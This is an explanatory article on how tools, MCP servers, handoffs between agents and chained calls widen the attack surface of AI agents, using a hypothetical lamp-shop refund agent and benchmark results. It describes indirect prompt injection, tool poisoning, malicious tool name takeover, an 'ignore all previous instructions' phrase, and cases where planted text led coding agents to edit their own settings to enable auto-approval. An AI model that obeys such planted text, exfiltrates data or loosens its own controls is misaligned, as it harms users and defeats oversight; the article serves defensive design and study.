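# How tools, handoffs and chained calls change the attack surface of AI agents

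## Agents, tools, handoffs and the meaning of attack surface

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. It receives a task, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. It acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software provides, such as reading mail, querying a database or running code. Some systems divide the work among several agents, which pass tasks and results to one another.

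Agents raise a security problem that ordinary chatbots mostly do not, because agents act on text that strangers wrote. A hostile web page may lead a chatbot to give a bad answer, but it may lead an agent to send an email or delete a file. Each tool, further call or handoff to another agent adds a place where hostile text can enter, data can go wrong or an error can spread. Builders therefore have to ask how much exposure each addition brings and whether a simpler design would be easier to defend and audit.

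### One agent answers a customer's mail

A customer of a hypothetical lamp shop writes that her lamp arrived broken and asks for her money back. The shop runs an agent with four tools: one reads the mailbox, one looks up orders, one issues refunds and one sends replies.

Before the agent opens any mail, its context (the text available to the model at that moment) already includes a system prompt, the definitions of the four tools and a staff member's request to deal with the new mail. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions. Each tool definition has a name, a plain-language description and a list of the arguments the tool takes.

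The model responds with a request to call the mail tool. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model only emits a structured request; the application runs the operation and adds the output to the conversation. The customer's mail is now in the context, below the system prompt and the tool definitions. The model processes the whole context again, finds order number 1047 in the mail and requests a lookup. The result shows a lamp at 80 euros, and the model requests a refund of 80 euros, then a call to send the customer a reply. The loop stops when the model produces a response with no tool call.

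These are chained calls, because the order number from the mail went into the lookup and the price from the lookup went into the refund. A complex job can chain dozens of them. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that everything in a session, including tool outputs, accumulates in the same context. When the context is nearly full, Anthropic's software replaces the older messages with a summary, which may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. If the member of staff typed "no refunds above 100 euros" at the start of a long session, that limit could disappear. Anthropic advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the software includes in every request.

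### Where the tools come from

The lamp shop doesn't have to write its own tools. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a common way for agents to find and call tools that other people have built. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes it as the de facto standard. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on another company's. The application in which the agent runs, known as the host, opens a separate connection to each server and asks for a list of tools. The server returns their names, descriptions and argument formats. The host then merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture overview*). When the model picks a tool, the host forwards the call to the right server and brings back the result.

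The protocol is designed to isolate servers from each other. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, states that a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. If the shop adds a parcel-tracking server run by a courier, the courier cannot open the shop's mailbox. But the model still reads the courier's tool descriptions and results in the same context as the customer's mail and the shop's own instructions, so text from one server can affect what the agent does with a tool from another.

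Some safeguards depend on the host. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. A server may label its tools, for example as read-only, but the host must treat those labels as untrusted unless it trusts the server. The list of tools may also change, so the description someone checked at installation may not be the one the model later receives.

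### Why planted text works

Older software can keep data separate from commands. For example, a web shop that stores customers' names in a database can use parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and fill in the name afterwards, so the database engine can never interpret the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C points out that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. It predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks from a model's internal signals, explains that mail, web pages and trusted instructions become one sequence of tokens, processed by the same layers of the network.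 Developers can put outside text between markers or label it as untrusted, which helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that such labels do not create a hard security boundary.

Suppose the mail about the broken lamp also contains a line in white letters on a white background, telling the agent to refund the customer's last ten orders. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone with no access to the system writes text that the system later processes and the model takes as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. The planted line may fail, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses that a detector that recognises an injection in the input has not shown that the injection controlled the response.

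Tool poisoning puts the instruction in a tool's description. The description of the courier's tracking tool might end with an instruction to copy the customer's address and payment details into the "notes" argument of every call. No customer has written anything hostile, and the model has read the instruction before calling any tool. *MCP-ITP* (2026), which automates the creation of such attacks, treats tool poisoning as a specialised form of indirect prompt injection that enters when the host registers the tool. In the variant it studies, the description changes how the agent uses other tools, so the agent never has to call the poisoned one.

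Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, trace three fields that pass from an MCP server into the model's context verbatim and unchecked. The model uses the tool's description when it plans, the argument descriptions when it fills in the arguments, and the response when it processes the result. They count hostile text in any of these fields as tool poisoning. Shen and colleagues distinguish poisoned descriptions from indirect prompt injection. This distinction is useful because a hostile response reaches the model only if the agent makes the call, while a poisoned description is usually in the context from the start of every task. Some software, including Anthropic's, now loads MCP descriptions only on demand.

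David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he argues that language models are inherently confusable, and that designers should therefore assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent has. He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that reads mail from strangers should then have only tools that a stranger could be allowed to use. This rule is hard for the lamp shop to follow because its agent's main job is to issue refunds.

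### Half the task goes to a second agent

One option is to let the first agent read the mail and have a second agent issue the refund. Whether this helps depends on what information the handoff passes to the second agent, which varies between current products.

OpenAI's *Handoffs*, which documents the company's toolkit for building agents, describes a setup in which the second agent appears to the first as another tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". After the call, the refund agent takes over the conversation and by default sees all of it, though the developer can add a filter, for instance to remove earlier tool calls. *Multi Agent*, from the documentation of UK AISI, a British government institute that tests AI models, distinguishes a handoff from an ordinary tool call by the receiving agent's ability to see the history and add to it. With the full history, the hostile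 white-on-white line reaches the refund agent intact, so splitting the two jobs between agents has not kept it away from the agent that handles the money.

Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* describes a setup in which agents share much less context. Except for a special kind that copies the conversation, a subagent gets its own system prompt, some project files, its tool definitions and a single message from the parent agent. It does not get the parent's conversation, tool results or system prompt, and it sends back only its final message. The parent's message to the refund agent might be just "Refund order 1047, 80 euros, item broken".

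If the first agent ignored the hidden line, that message leaves it out. The message also leaves out the mail, any refund limit in the parent's system prompt, and any sign of which words came from a stranger. If the first agent instead obeyed the hidden line and asked for ten refunds, the second receives a clear request from another agent and has no mail to check it against. A narrow handoff lets less hostile text through, but it also passes on less of the evidence that could expose that text.

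In Anthropic's toolkit, a subagent also inherits every tool available to subagents unless the developer lists its tools, so a helper meant only to summarise a complaint could end up able to send mail. When the subagent finishes, the software scans its final message for text that imitates the system's control tags or the start of a new speaker's turn, and for mentions of permission settings. It neutralises the imitations and flags some matches, but it never removes or rewords anything. An ordinary sentence recommending ten refunds would go unflagged because it matches none of these patterns.

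When a system has more than two agents, the pattern of links between them, or topology, matters. In a star, everything passes through an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and collects the results. Anthropic's parent agent and subagents form a star, as do the agents in OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* when a manager calls specialists as tools and keeps ownership of the reply. In a chain, each agent passes the work to the next, as when a triage agent hands a customer to a billing agent, which hands the customer to a refunds agent. The last agent depends on all the agents before it. In a mesh, any agent can write to any other. Anthropic's subagents come close to this when they have a messaging tool, since each then starts with a list of the other named agents in the session. A defender can inspect all the traffic in a star at the orchestrator, but this central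 role also makes the orchestrator a valuable target. A mesh has no central agent to inspect or capture, and malicious text can spread through it by more routes.

### Attack surface and how to state a risk

The American standards agency NIST defines *attack surface* in its glossary as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For the lamp shop, the ways in include the body of each mail, the tool descriptions and any free-text notes in the order records. An attacker could try to cause an effect through the refund tool and take data out through the reply tool. Shen and colleagues stress that agents are unusual because any text the model reads is part of the attack surface, even where nobody can change the code.

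Formal measures of attack surface also have to account for tools becoming dangerous in combination, which a list of points misses. In a post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) observe that a tool for searching mail is neither safe nor dangerous on its own. They draw on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. One planted text can lead an agent with all three to read something private and send it away. Because users mix tools from several servers, the maintainers place the risk in the session as a whole. The lamp shop's agent has all three through its four ordinary tools.

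The standard remedy is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the access its task needs. If a refund tool can send money only to the original card, and never more than the price of the order being refunded, a hijacked agent can do much less harm with it.

Researchers usually compare systems by attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The figure means little without a threat model (a statement of who attacks, what they control and what they want). It also depends on what counts as success. Shaikh and Montaruli separate three levels of evidence: that the agent's software sent the call the attacker wanted, that the attacker's server received contact, and that a secret verifiably arrived there. A study that measures only the first level can report a high rate without showing that any data left the system.

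### Three harms and three attackers

People often discuss different harms as if they were one. In the lamp shop, an agent that refunds ten orders because of a hidden line has obeyed an attacker's instruction. If someone has instead corrupted the data, changing the order record so that an 80-euro lamp costs 800, the agent can follow every proper instruction and still overpay, and a filter that looks for commands will find none. Format checks do not help much either. MCP lets a server declare the form of its results so that the host can validate them, but 80 and 800 are both valid numbers.

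Agents can cause harm by mistake, without an attacker. MCP keeps no session between calls, so a server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model must include in its next call. A model that turns order 1047 into 1074 will refund the wrong customer, and a second agent that receives only the number will do the same without flagging a problem. An attack can also lead to a later mistake, as when an agent obeys a planted instruction and writes a false entry into a record that another agent then relies on. Least privilege limits the damage in all of these cases, but it doesn't stop an agent that is allowed to issue refunds from refunding the wrong customer.

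Where there is an attacker, it matters which one.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious outsider | Text that the agent will read in the course of its work | Hides a line in a mail |
| Malicious tool provider | A tool's description, argument descriptions and responses | Runs the parcel-tracking server |
| Malicious user | The request itself | Types into the shop's chat window |

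The outsider depends on the agent coming across the text, and the person harmed is typically the agent's own user, as *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) points out. The tool provider is better placed. In Shaikh and Montaruli's threat model, the provider publishes a server, the victim installs it, and poisoned text then arrives through the normal channel, alongside text from legitimate servers. The provider still cannot change the system prompt, the user's messages or the model.

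A malicious user attacks from inside the conversation and can harm the shop or its other customers. The same customer can be an outsider or a user, depending on how she contacts the shop. When she sends an email, she is an outsider, because the agent works for the staff and her email is only material for it to read. In the chat window she is the user, and the agent is supposed to follow her instructions. Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not help the shop against a malicious user. The shop has to decide what any customer may have the agent do, and enforce that outside the model.

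## Theory: counting entry points, paths and compound error

Arithmetic alone explains part of the growth in exposure. Each tool adds a few places where text can enter, but the number of harmful tool combinations grows much faster, and small error rates compound over a long task. Simple formulas show which additions increase risk the most, but their assumptions often don't hold for real agents.

### Weighting entry points by damage and effort

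The usual way of measuring attack surface is older than language-model agents. *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) proposed a metric for comparing similar systems, such as two mail servers. It covers methods, channels and data, all of which have counterparts in an agent. Methods are the functions through which data enter or leave a system, and channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as network sockets. The data are persistent files and records, where an attacker can write something for the system to read later.

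| Resource in the 2007 metric | In the lamp shop |
|---|---|
| Methods | The tools for mail, orders, refunds and replies |
| Channels | The mailbox, the chat window, the connection to the courier's MCP server |
| Persistent data | Order records, free-text notes, files that later sessions read |

Manadhata and colleagues warn that just counting these resources is misleading, because some are far more useful to an attacker than others. For each resource, they divide the damage an attacker could do with it by the effort of gaining the access rights to use it. They then add up these ratios separately for methods, channels and data, which gives three totals. A higher total means that an attacker who finds a bug can probably do more harm with less work, not that the system has more bugs.

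In the lamp shop, the refund tool has a very high ratio. It moves money, and because the agent already holds the access rights, an outsider needs only the shop's email address to influence the tool.

The metric also separates direct entry points, which receive data from outside the system, from indirect ones, which receive it from another function in the system. In ordinary software, the code fixes which functions can pass data to which others, but Manadhata and colleagues found no program that could trace all these connections automatically, so their totals were too low. Agents are even harder to trace because the model can copy text from any tool's result into any tool's arguments. Every tool that takes an argument is therefore a possible indirect entry point.

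Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply a similar weighting to agents. They score each tool the model can see at a given step: 0 if it only reads, 1 if it makes changes the user can reverse, and 4 if its action is irreversible, visible to outsiders or moves something of value. The lamp shop's agent scores 8, with 4 points for refunds and 4 for replies. The mail and order tools add nothing because they only read, but a thief who wants customers' addresses needs the mail tool to deliver the instruction and the order tool to fetch the data. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their scores miss dangerous combinations of tools. The three totals of the 2007 metric have the same gap because they also add up resources one at a time.

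### Why harmful paths multiply

Suppose the shop grows and its agent has ten tools. Four read text from outside, such as mail and product reviews, three can access private data, and three can send data out. To steal data, an attacker has to plant an instruction in text that one of the first four tools reads, and the instruction has to make the agent get private data with one of the next three and send it out with one of the last three. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 possible paths.

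If the shop adds a fifth reader, the agent has 10% more tools but 25% more paths. Other changes have very different effects:

| Change to the ten-tool agent | Tools | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 36 |
| Add one reader | 11 | 45 |
| Add one tool that reads outside text, reaches private data and sends | 11 | 80 |
| Double every group | 20 | 288 |
| Remove one tool from each group | 7 | 12 |
| Remove all three senders | 7 | 0 |

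Some tools do all three jobs. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public issues (which anyone can file), read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed the private content.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's attack surface as growing with the product of the additions rather than their sum. This is right for the number of paths, but the number of entry points grows with the sum. After the fifth reader is added, a defender who inspects each tool separately has eleven things to inspect, while an attacker has 45 combinations to try.

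However, a path counted in theory may be useless to an attacker. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured this overcount for skills, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that extend a coding agent. In a public registry, 651 skills passed inspection individually, forming 211,575 pairs. An automatic scan flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together had a forbidden combination of abilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. A human reviewer checked 200 of the flagged pairs. After weighting for how common each combination was, 18.2% of flagged pairs were real risks, so the raw count was about five times too high.

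The model's behaviour also affects whether an available path leads to harm. Wang and colleagues asked agents to download and run a file, using skills that made this possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 at least started the download in all 39 trials, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded the file but did not run it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate control, agents complied most often when they had no skills installed. The installed skills determined what an agent could reach, but had little to do with whether it complied. Because the agents were asked directly rather than through planted text, the trials do not show how often an injection would succeed.

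A count of paths can also be too low. *MATRA* (2026), which models threats to the agent OpenClaw, includes only the combinations that the agent's architecture allows, but it finds ways for data to leave that a list of tools would miss. OpenClaw can put private data into a web address in its reply, and the user's chat program then fetches that address automatically, so the data leaves without a sending tool. OpenClaw's command tool runs inside an isolated container, but its browser and message tool run outside it, so data can still leave through those two when the container's network is cut off.

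Entry points are also easy to undercount. If outside companies supply all ten of the shop's tools, those companies can plant instructions in each tool's description. That raises the number of entry points from four to at least ten, and the number of paths from 36 to at least 90.

An agent's set of tools is also not always fixed. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises flaws that security researcher Johann Rehberger found in coding agents. Planted text could lead the agent Amp to edit its own settings file to enable new commands and MCP servers. In GitHub Copilot, a similar edit switched on automatic approval of every command. A tool that can write to the settings file is therefore as useful to an attacker as all the tools it can switch on, whatever its score on a list.

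### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The number of paths for stealing data is the product of the number of tools of each kind, so it is zero if any kind is missing. An agent with thirty tools that reach private data and thirty that read outside text has no such path if it can't send anything out, while an agent with one tool of each kind has one. Willison observes that vendors usually fix these flaws by blocking the channel through which the data was sent. Nobody does this for users who combine tools from different sources, and he advises them to avoid combining all three kinds.

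Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or issuing a refund. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should work only under supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. The rule is based on a guideline for programmers of the Chromium browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, notes that the guideline dates from 2019 and lets code combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

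Meta gives the example of an agent that manages email. A spam message contains instructions to collect the user's private mail and forward it to the attacker. The user can block this by letting the agent read mail only from trusted senders, by running it where it has no sensitive data, or by letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person approves the draft. Each option removes one property and limits the agent's usefulness in a different way.

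The rule covers the whole session because text stays in the agent's context after the agent has read it. Meta still allows an agent to change its properties partway through. It may browse the web first and open internal systems later, provided that it permanently loses its ability to communicate. Turning off the browser alone would not be enough, because any hostile page the agent had already read would still be in its context.

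Willison welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft, and planted text can do other damage. But in *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objects to Meta's original diagram, which marked the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as "safe", because that pair can do harm even when the agent has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" was meant to cover any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without such access could change things only somewhere harmless, such as an isolated test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

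This reply makes the rule consistent, but the rule now depends heavily on which systems the builder considers sensitive. Suppose the lamp shop removes the order lookup and keeps an agent that reads mail and issues refunds. The agent has no private records to steal, but a line planted in an email can still cost the shop money. The Rule of Two covers this case only if the shop classes the refund system as sensitive. The path count should also include attacks that don't need private data. If the ten-tool agent also had one tool for refunds and one for deleting records, it would have another 4 × 2 = 8 harmful paths, each needing only two tools.

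Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. The rule does not address an agent's own mistakes, and human approval fails if the person clicks "yes" without reading.

### Counting the links between agents

Handoffs add links, and how many depends on the topology. A star or a chain of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, while a mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The table also gives the number of routes from one agent to another that don't pass through any agent twice.

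| Topology | Links among 6 agents | Links among 12 agents | Routes between two of the 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Chain | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Mesh | 15 | 66 | 65 |

A filter on one link of a star or chain can inspect everything that passes between the agents on either side. In the mesh of six, a filter on the direct link between two agents leaves 64 other routes between them open.

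The star and the chain have the same number of links, but hostile text spreads through them differently. In a star, text that reaches any agent can reach all the others in at most two handoffs if the orchestrator passes it on. In a one-way chain of six agents, text that enters at the first can reach the other five, while text that enters at the last can reach no others. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a review of research on multi-agent security, likewise reports that topology changes how far an attack reaches and that some links matter more than others. There is still little evidence about handoffs. Of 74 papers on specific attack routes in *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), 24 used tool responses and only five used messages between agents.

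Links can also undo the separation the Rule of Two is meant to provide. Suppose one of the lamp shop's agents reads mail and looks up orders but cannot send anything, while another sends messages but never sees outside mail. Each has at most two of Meta's properties. If the first agent can pass free text to the second, the pair has all three, and a line planted in an email can lead the first to include a customer's address in its handoff and ask the second to send it. The shop therefore has to apply the rule to every group of agents that can pass text to one another. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem by Spera showing that agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may be able to reach it together. The theorem does not show how often this happens.

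### How errors build up over a chain of calls

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, the task needs every step to succeed, and failures are independent. The probability that all *n* steps succeed is then *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of steps right succeeds at a 20-step task about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

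A check can improve these figures, but the effect depends on where it is in the chain and what happens when it finds an error. The next table assumes 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and a check that catches 80% of errors and never rejects correct work.

| Design | Finishes correctly | Stops and asks for help | Finishes with an unnoticed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 36% | 0% | 64% |
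| One check of the final result | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| A check after each step that stops the run | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| A check after each step, with every caught error repaired | 82% | 0% | 18% |

Repair cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 1%, which more than doubles the share of correct results. But it also leaves more unnoticed errors than stopping does, because the agent carries on after each repair and can make more mistakes that the check misses. A shop that issues refunds may prefer an agent that often stops to one that finishes more jobs but gets 18% of them wrong.

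An agent can often recover from a failed step, but the formula *p*ⁿ treats every failure as final. If the agent looks up an order that does not exist, the tool returns an error and the agent can try again. If it retries once after each failure and every failure is visible, success over 20 steps rises from 36% to 95%. If half the failures are silent, success rises only to 59%. Looking up order 1074 instead of 1047 is a silent failure if both orders exist, because the tool returns a normal record.

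Failures may also share a cause. For example, an agent that misunderstands its task at the start may get every step wrong. The calculation is too pessimistic for steps that tend to fail together. If the 20 steps always succeed or fail together, the agent completes the task 95% of the time.

Shared causes have the opposite effect on checks. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, gives a formula for the probability that an agent makes an error and the checker misses it:

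*pq* + ρ√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *p* is the agent's error rate, *q* is the checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between the agent's errors and the checker's misses. The table above uses a correlation of zero, so 5% × 20% = 1% of steps contain an error that the checker misses. With a correlation of 0.3, about 3.6% do, and the success rate over 20 steps with repair falls from 82% to 48%. At about 0.46, the highest correlation possible with these two rates, the checker misses every error the agent makes.

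Banu warns that the agent's and checker's errors may be highly correlated when both use the same family of models, similar prompts or the same sources. He cites an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. A checker that catches 80% of errors in a test set may catch a much smaller share of the errors that its own model tends to make. Checking an order number against the customer's name in the database may be safer than asking a second copy of the model.

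### Repeated exposure to attacks

An attacker needs to get past the agent only once. If each hostile text succeeds with probability *q*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* texts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. At a 1% success rate per text, an attacker has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once with 50 texts.

Making the model ten times more resistant, so that each text succeeds 0.1% of the time, reduces that figure to about 5%. Letting the agent read only five of the 50 texts has almost exactly the same effect, so a builder who cannot improve the model can still reduce the risk by limiting what the agent reads.

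Willison uses similar reasoning to dismiss products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. If every attack that gets past such a filter succeeds, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

*k* is the number of hostile texts, not the number of calls. An agent that queries a database twenty times has twenty chances to make a mistake, but the queries add no exposure to planted text if outsiders cannot write to the database. Reading twenty web pages may add both kinds of risk. A hostile text that fails at first remains in the context and may influence a later step, so counting it once can understate the risk.

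Long chains can also work against the attacker, because each additional action an attack needs is another chance for it to fail. In *MATRA*, an attacker who wants to steal data must both manipulate the model and get the data out. If planted text redirects the agent in 10% of attempts, and the data get out in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 5% of the time.

The assumption of independence is doubtful here too. A model that ignores a hidden line once will probably ignore it again, so the formula overstates the danger from fifty copies of the same line sent to the same model. It can understate the danger when an attacker changes the text after each failure, because the success rate can rise with every attempt.

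Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. Willison reports that *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and others, tested 12 published defences with attacks that could be revised repeatedly, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. A builder who measures a 1% success rate with a fixed list of attacks should therefore replace that 1% in the formula with the rate an attacker can reach after watching how the agent responds. An outsider who emails the lamp shop can adapt in this way because every attempt gets a reply.

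### Error amplification in a group of agents

Banu also derives a limit on how much a group of agents can amplify errors. In his model, *n* agents each handle one subtask and make an error with probability *p*. Without review, the combined result fails if any agent makes an error, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is never more than *np*, so the group fails at most *n* times as often as a single agent with error rate *p*. If a central agent reviews all the work and catches a share *d* of the errors, the limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*) times.

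In Banu's example, three agents write parts of a software change and each has a 10% error rate. Without review, the combined change fails about 27% of the time, which is 2.7 times one agent's error rate, an amplification of 2.7. If a reviewer catches half the errors, the change fails about 14% of the time, an amplification of 1.4. For six agents that each have a 5% error rate, a reviewer that catches 80% of errors reduces the amplification from about 5.3 to 1.2.

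The bound assumes that the agents' errors are independent, that the reviewer is equally good at spotting errors in every subtask and that a single surviving error ruins the result. Some systems do not fit these assumptions. For example, if three agents vote on the same question and each has an independent 10% chance of error, the majority is wrong less than 3% of the time, so the extra agents reduce errors. Banu therefore treats the amplification factors that Kim and colleagues measured in real systems as support for the ranking of designs, and does not put them into the formula.

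A more basic problem with the comparison is that the single agent in Banu's ratio has one chance to fail, while the group has *n*. A single agent that did all three parts of the software change, with a 10% error rate on each, would also fail 27% of the time. The amplification in the formula depends on the number of subtasks, not on how many agents share them. To show that handoffs themselves make things worse, a study would have to show that they introduce or hide errors.

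Another of Banu's theorems gives a reason to expect this. An agent that receives a summary cannot have more information about the earlier work than the agent that wrote the summary, and it has less whenever the summary omits something relevant. It then has to reconstruct what is missing. Banu gives the example of a bug fix with three steps of 100 tokens each. A single agent uses 300 tokens. Three agents need two handoffs, each with 25 tokens for the message and 20 for reconstruction, for a total of 390. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and the extra tokens may be worthwhile if one of the agents has a skill or a source of information that the others lack. If the reconstruction fails, the next agent starts from a worse position, and its error rate is no longer the fixed *p* that the amplification bound assumes.

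## Experiments that vary the tools an agent has

Each new tool can add ways for an agent to cause harm, but experiments have not shown that attacks succeed steadily more often as the number of tools grows. An attack's success depends more on which part of a tool carries the hostile text and whether the agent has a legitimate tool it could use instead. The effect on reliability is clearer, as agents that load hundreds of tool descriptions at once choose the wrong tool more often and sometimes call no tool when they need one.

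### A baseline from 2024

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) built *InjecAgent*, the first benchmark for indirect prompt injection against agents with tools. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 17 ordinary requests that lead the agent to read text outsiders can edit, and 62 instructions an attacker might plant in that text. Pairing every request with every instruction gives 1,054 tests. In one test, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review tells the agent to book an appointment with a surgeon.

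On the same set of tests, the attack's success rate varied severalfold with the model's training and the attacker's wording. GPT-4 obeyed the planted instruction in 24% of cases when it worked from a general prompt explaining how to use tools, and in 47% when the attacker added a fixed line ordering it to ignore all previous instructions. A version of GPT-4 trained specifically to call tools obeyed about 7% of the time, with or without the extra line. On Claude 2, the line lowered the success rate from 11% to 3%.

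About half of the planted instructions were attempts to steal data, which takes one call to fetch the data and a second to send it to the attacker. GPT-4 with the general prompt fetched the data in 33% of these cases. When it fetched the data, it went on to send it 98% of the time, so the second call gave the user almost no protection.

These models are now several generations old and the attacks used fixed wording, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current agents fail. They are also of little use for judging the effect of toolset size, because each attack needs one tool that reads outside text and one or two that do harm, and the main comparison is between models.

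### The part of the tool that carries the attack

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested attacks through MCP using tools that actually ran. They collected 304 working tools from a public platform and altered copies to make 405 attack tools. Ten models worked on everyday tasks, such as searching for academic papers or planning a trip. An attack counted as successful if the test environment ended up as the attacker wanted, for example with a sensitive file changed. The average success rate across models and attack types was 40%, but it varied greatly depending on how the attack entered.

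| How the attack enters | Average of ten models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| A tool asks for an argument it does not need | 76.5% | 98.8% |
| A tool's response pretends to come from the user | 45.7% | 0.3% |
| A tool's response reports a false error and gives instructions for fixing it | 39.2% | 1.3% |
| A tool's description contains an instruction | 20.2% | 48.9% |
| An honest tool retrieves text in which an outsider has planted an instruction | 20.0% | 30.0% |

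The deceptive responses almost never worked on GPT-5, but it followed instructions in tool descriptions about half the time. A developer who tested only the responses would have concluded that GPT-5 was nearly immune. The attack with the highest average success rate is less alarming than that rate suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the tool requests the name of the language model, which is far less sensitive than a customer's address.

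A low attack success rate can also reflect an agent's poor use of tools. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest average rate, at 20%, but completed only 34% of its users' tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed 86% of its tasks, and 61% of attacks on it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable, because most attacks require the agent to use tools competently. GPT-5 is an exception, with 84% of tasks completed and 37% of attacks successful. An agent that resists attacks only because it uses its tools poorly may become more vulnerable when its developer switches to a better model.

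The benchmark also includes seven combined attacks. Two of them put one instruction in a tool's description and another in its response, and both succeeded more often than either of their parts alone. Adding a poisoned description to the fake user message raised the average success rate from 46% to 56%, and adding one to the false error raised it from 39% to 53%.

The other five combinations did worse than the simpler attacks they were built on. In three of them, the malicious tool competes with a harmless one and has a description that begins with praise such as "This is the best tool in the world." The success rate fell from 76.5% to 42.5% for the unneeded argument, from 46% to 32% for the fake user message and from 39% to 30% for the false error. The likely reason is that the agent first has to choose the malicious tool over a harmless competitor, which the simpler attacks did not include.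 These comparisons suggest that adding a harmless tool can lower the success rate, although the praise changed at the same time.

In a broader comparison from the same benchmark, the attack types that Zhang and colleagues tested with benign tools present succeeded about 27% of the time on average, compared with about 54% for those tested without benign tools. But the two groups contain different attacks, so the benign tools may explain only part of the gap.

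*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a malicious tool appears while an agent is already working. The experiment used WebMCP, a new protocol that lets a web page offer tools directly to a visiting agent. Many pages load scripts from other companies, such as advertisers, and those scripts can also register tools. An attacker who controls such a script can therefore add a tool to a page that someone else owns.

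The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash four tasks, including an online purchase and a driver update. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | User's task still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register a malicious tool under an honest tool's name before the honest one loads | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
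| Remove an honest tool and take over its name | 100% | 100% | 82% | 18% |
| Describe the malicious tool as a required step | 78% | 38% | 62% | 81% |
| Put a similar instruction in a 1,203-word description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 85% |
| Add a malicious tool with a neutral name and description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81% |

The last row is the most relevant to the question of tool count. The extra tool had no effect when its name and description gave the agent no reason to use it.

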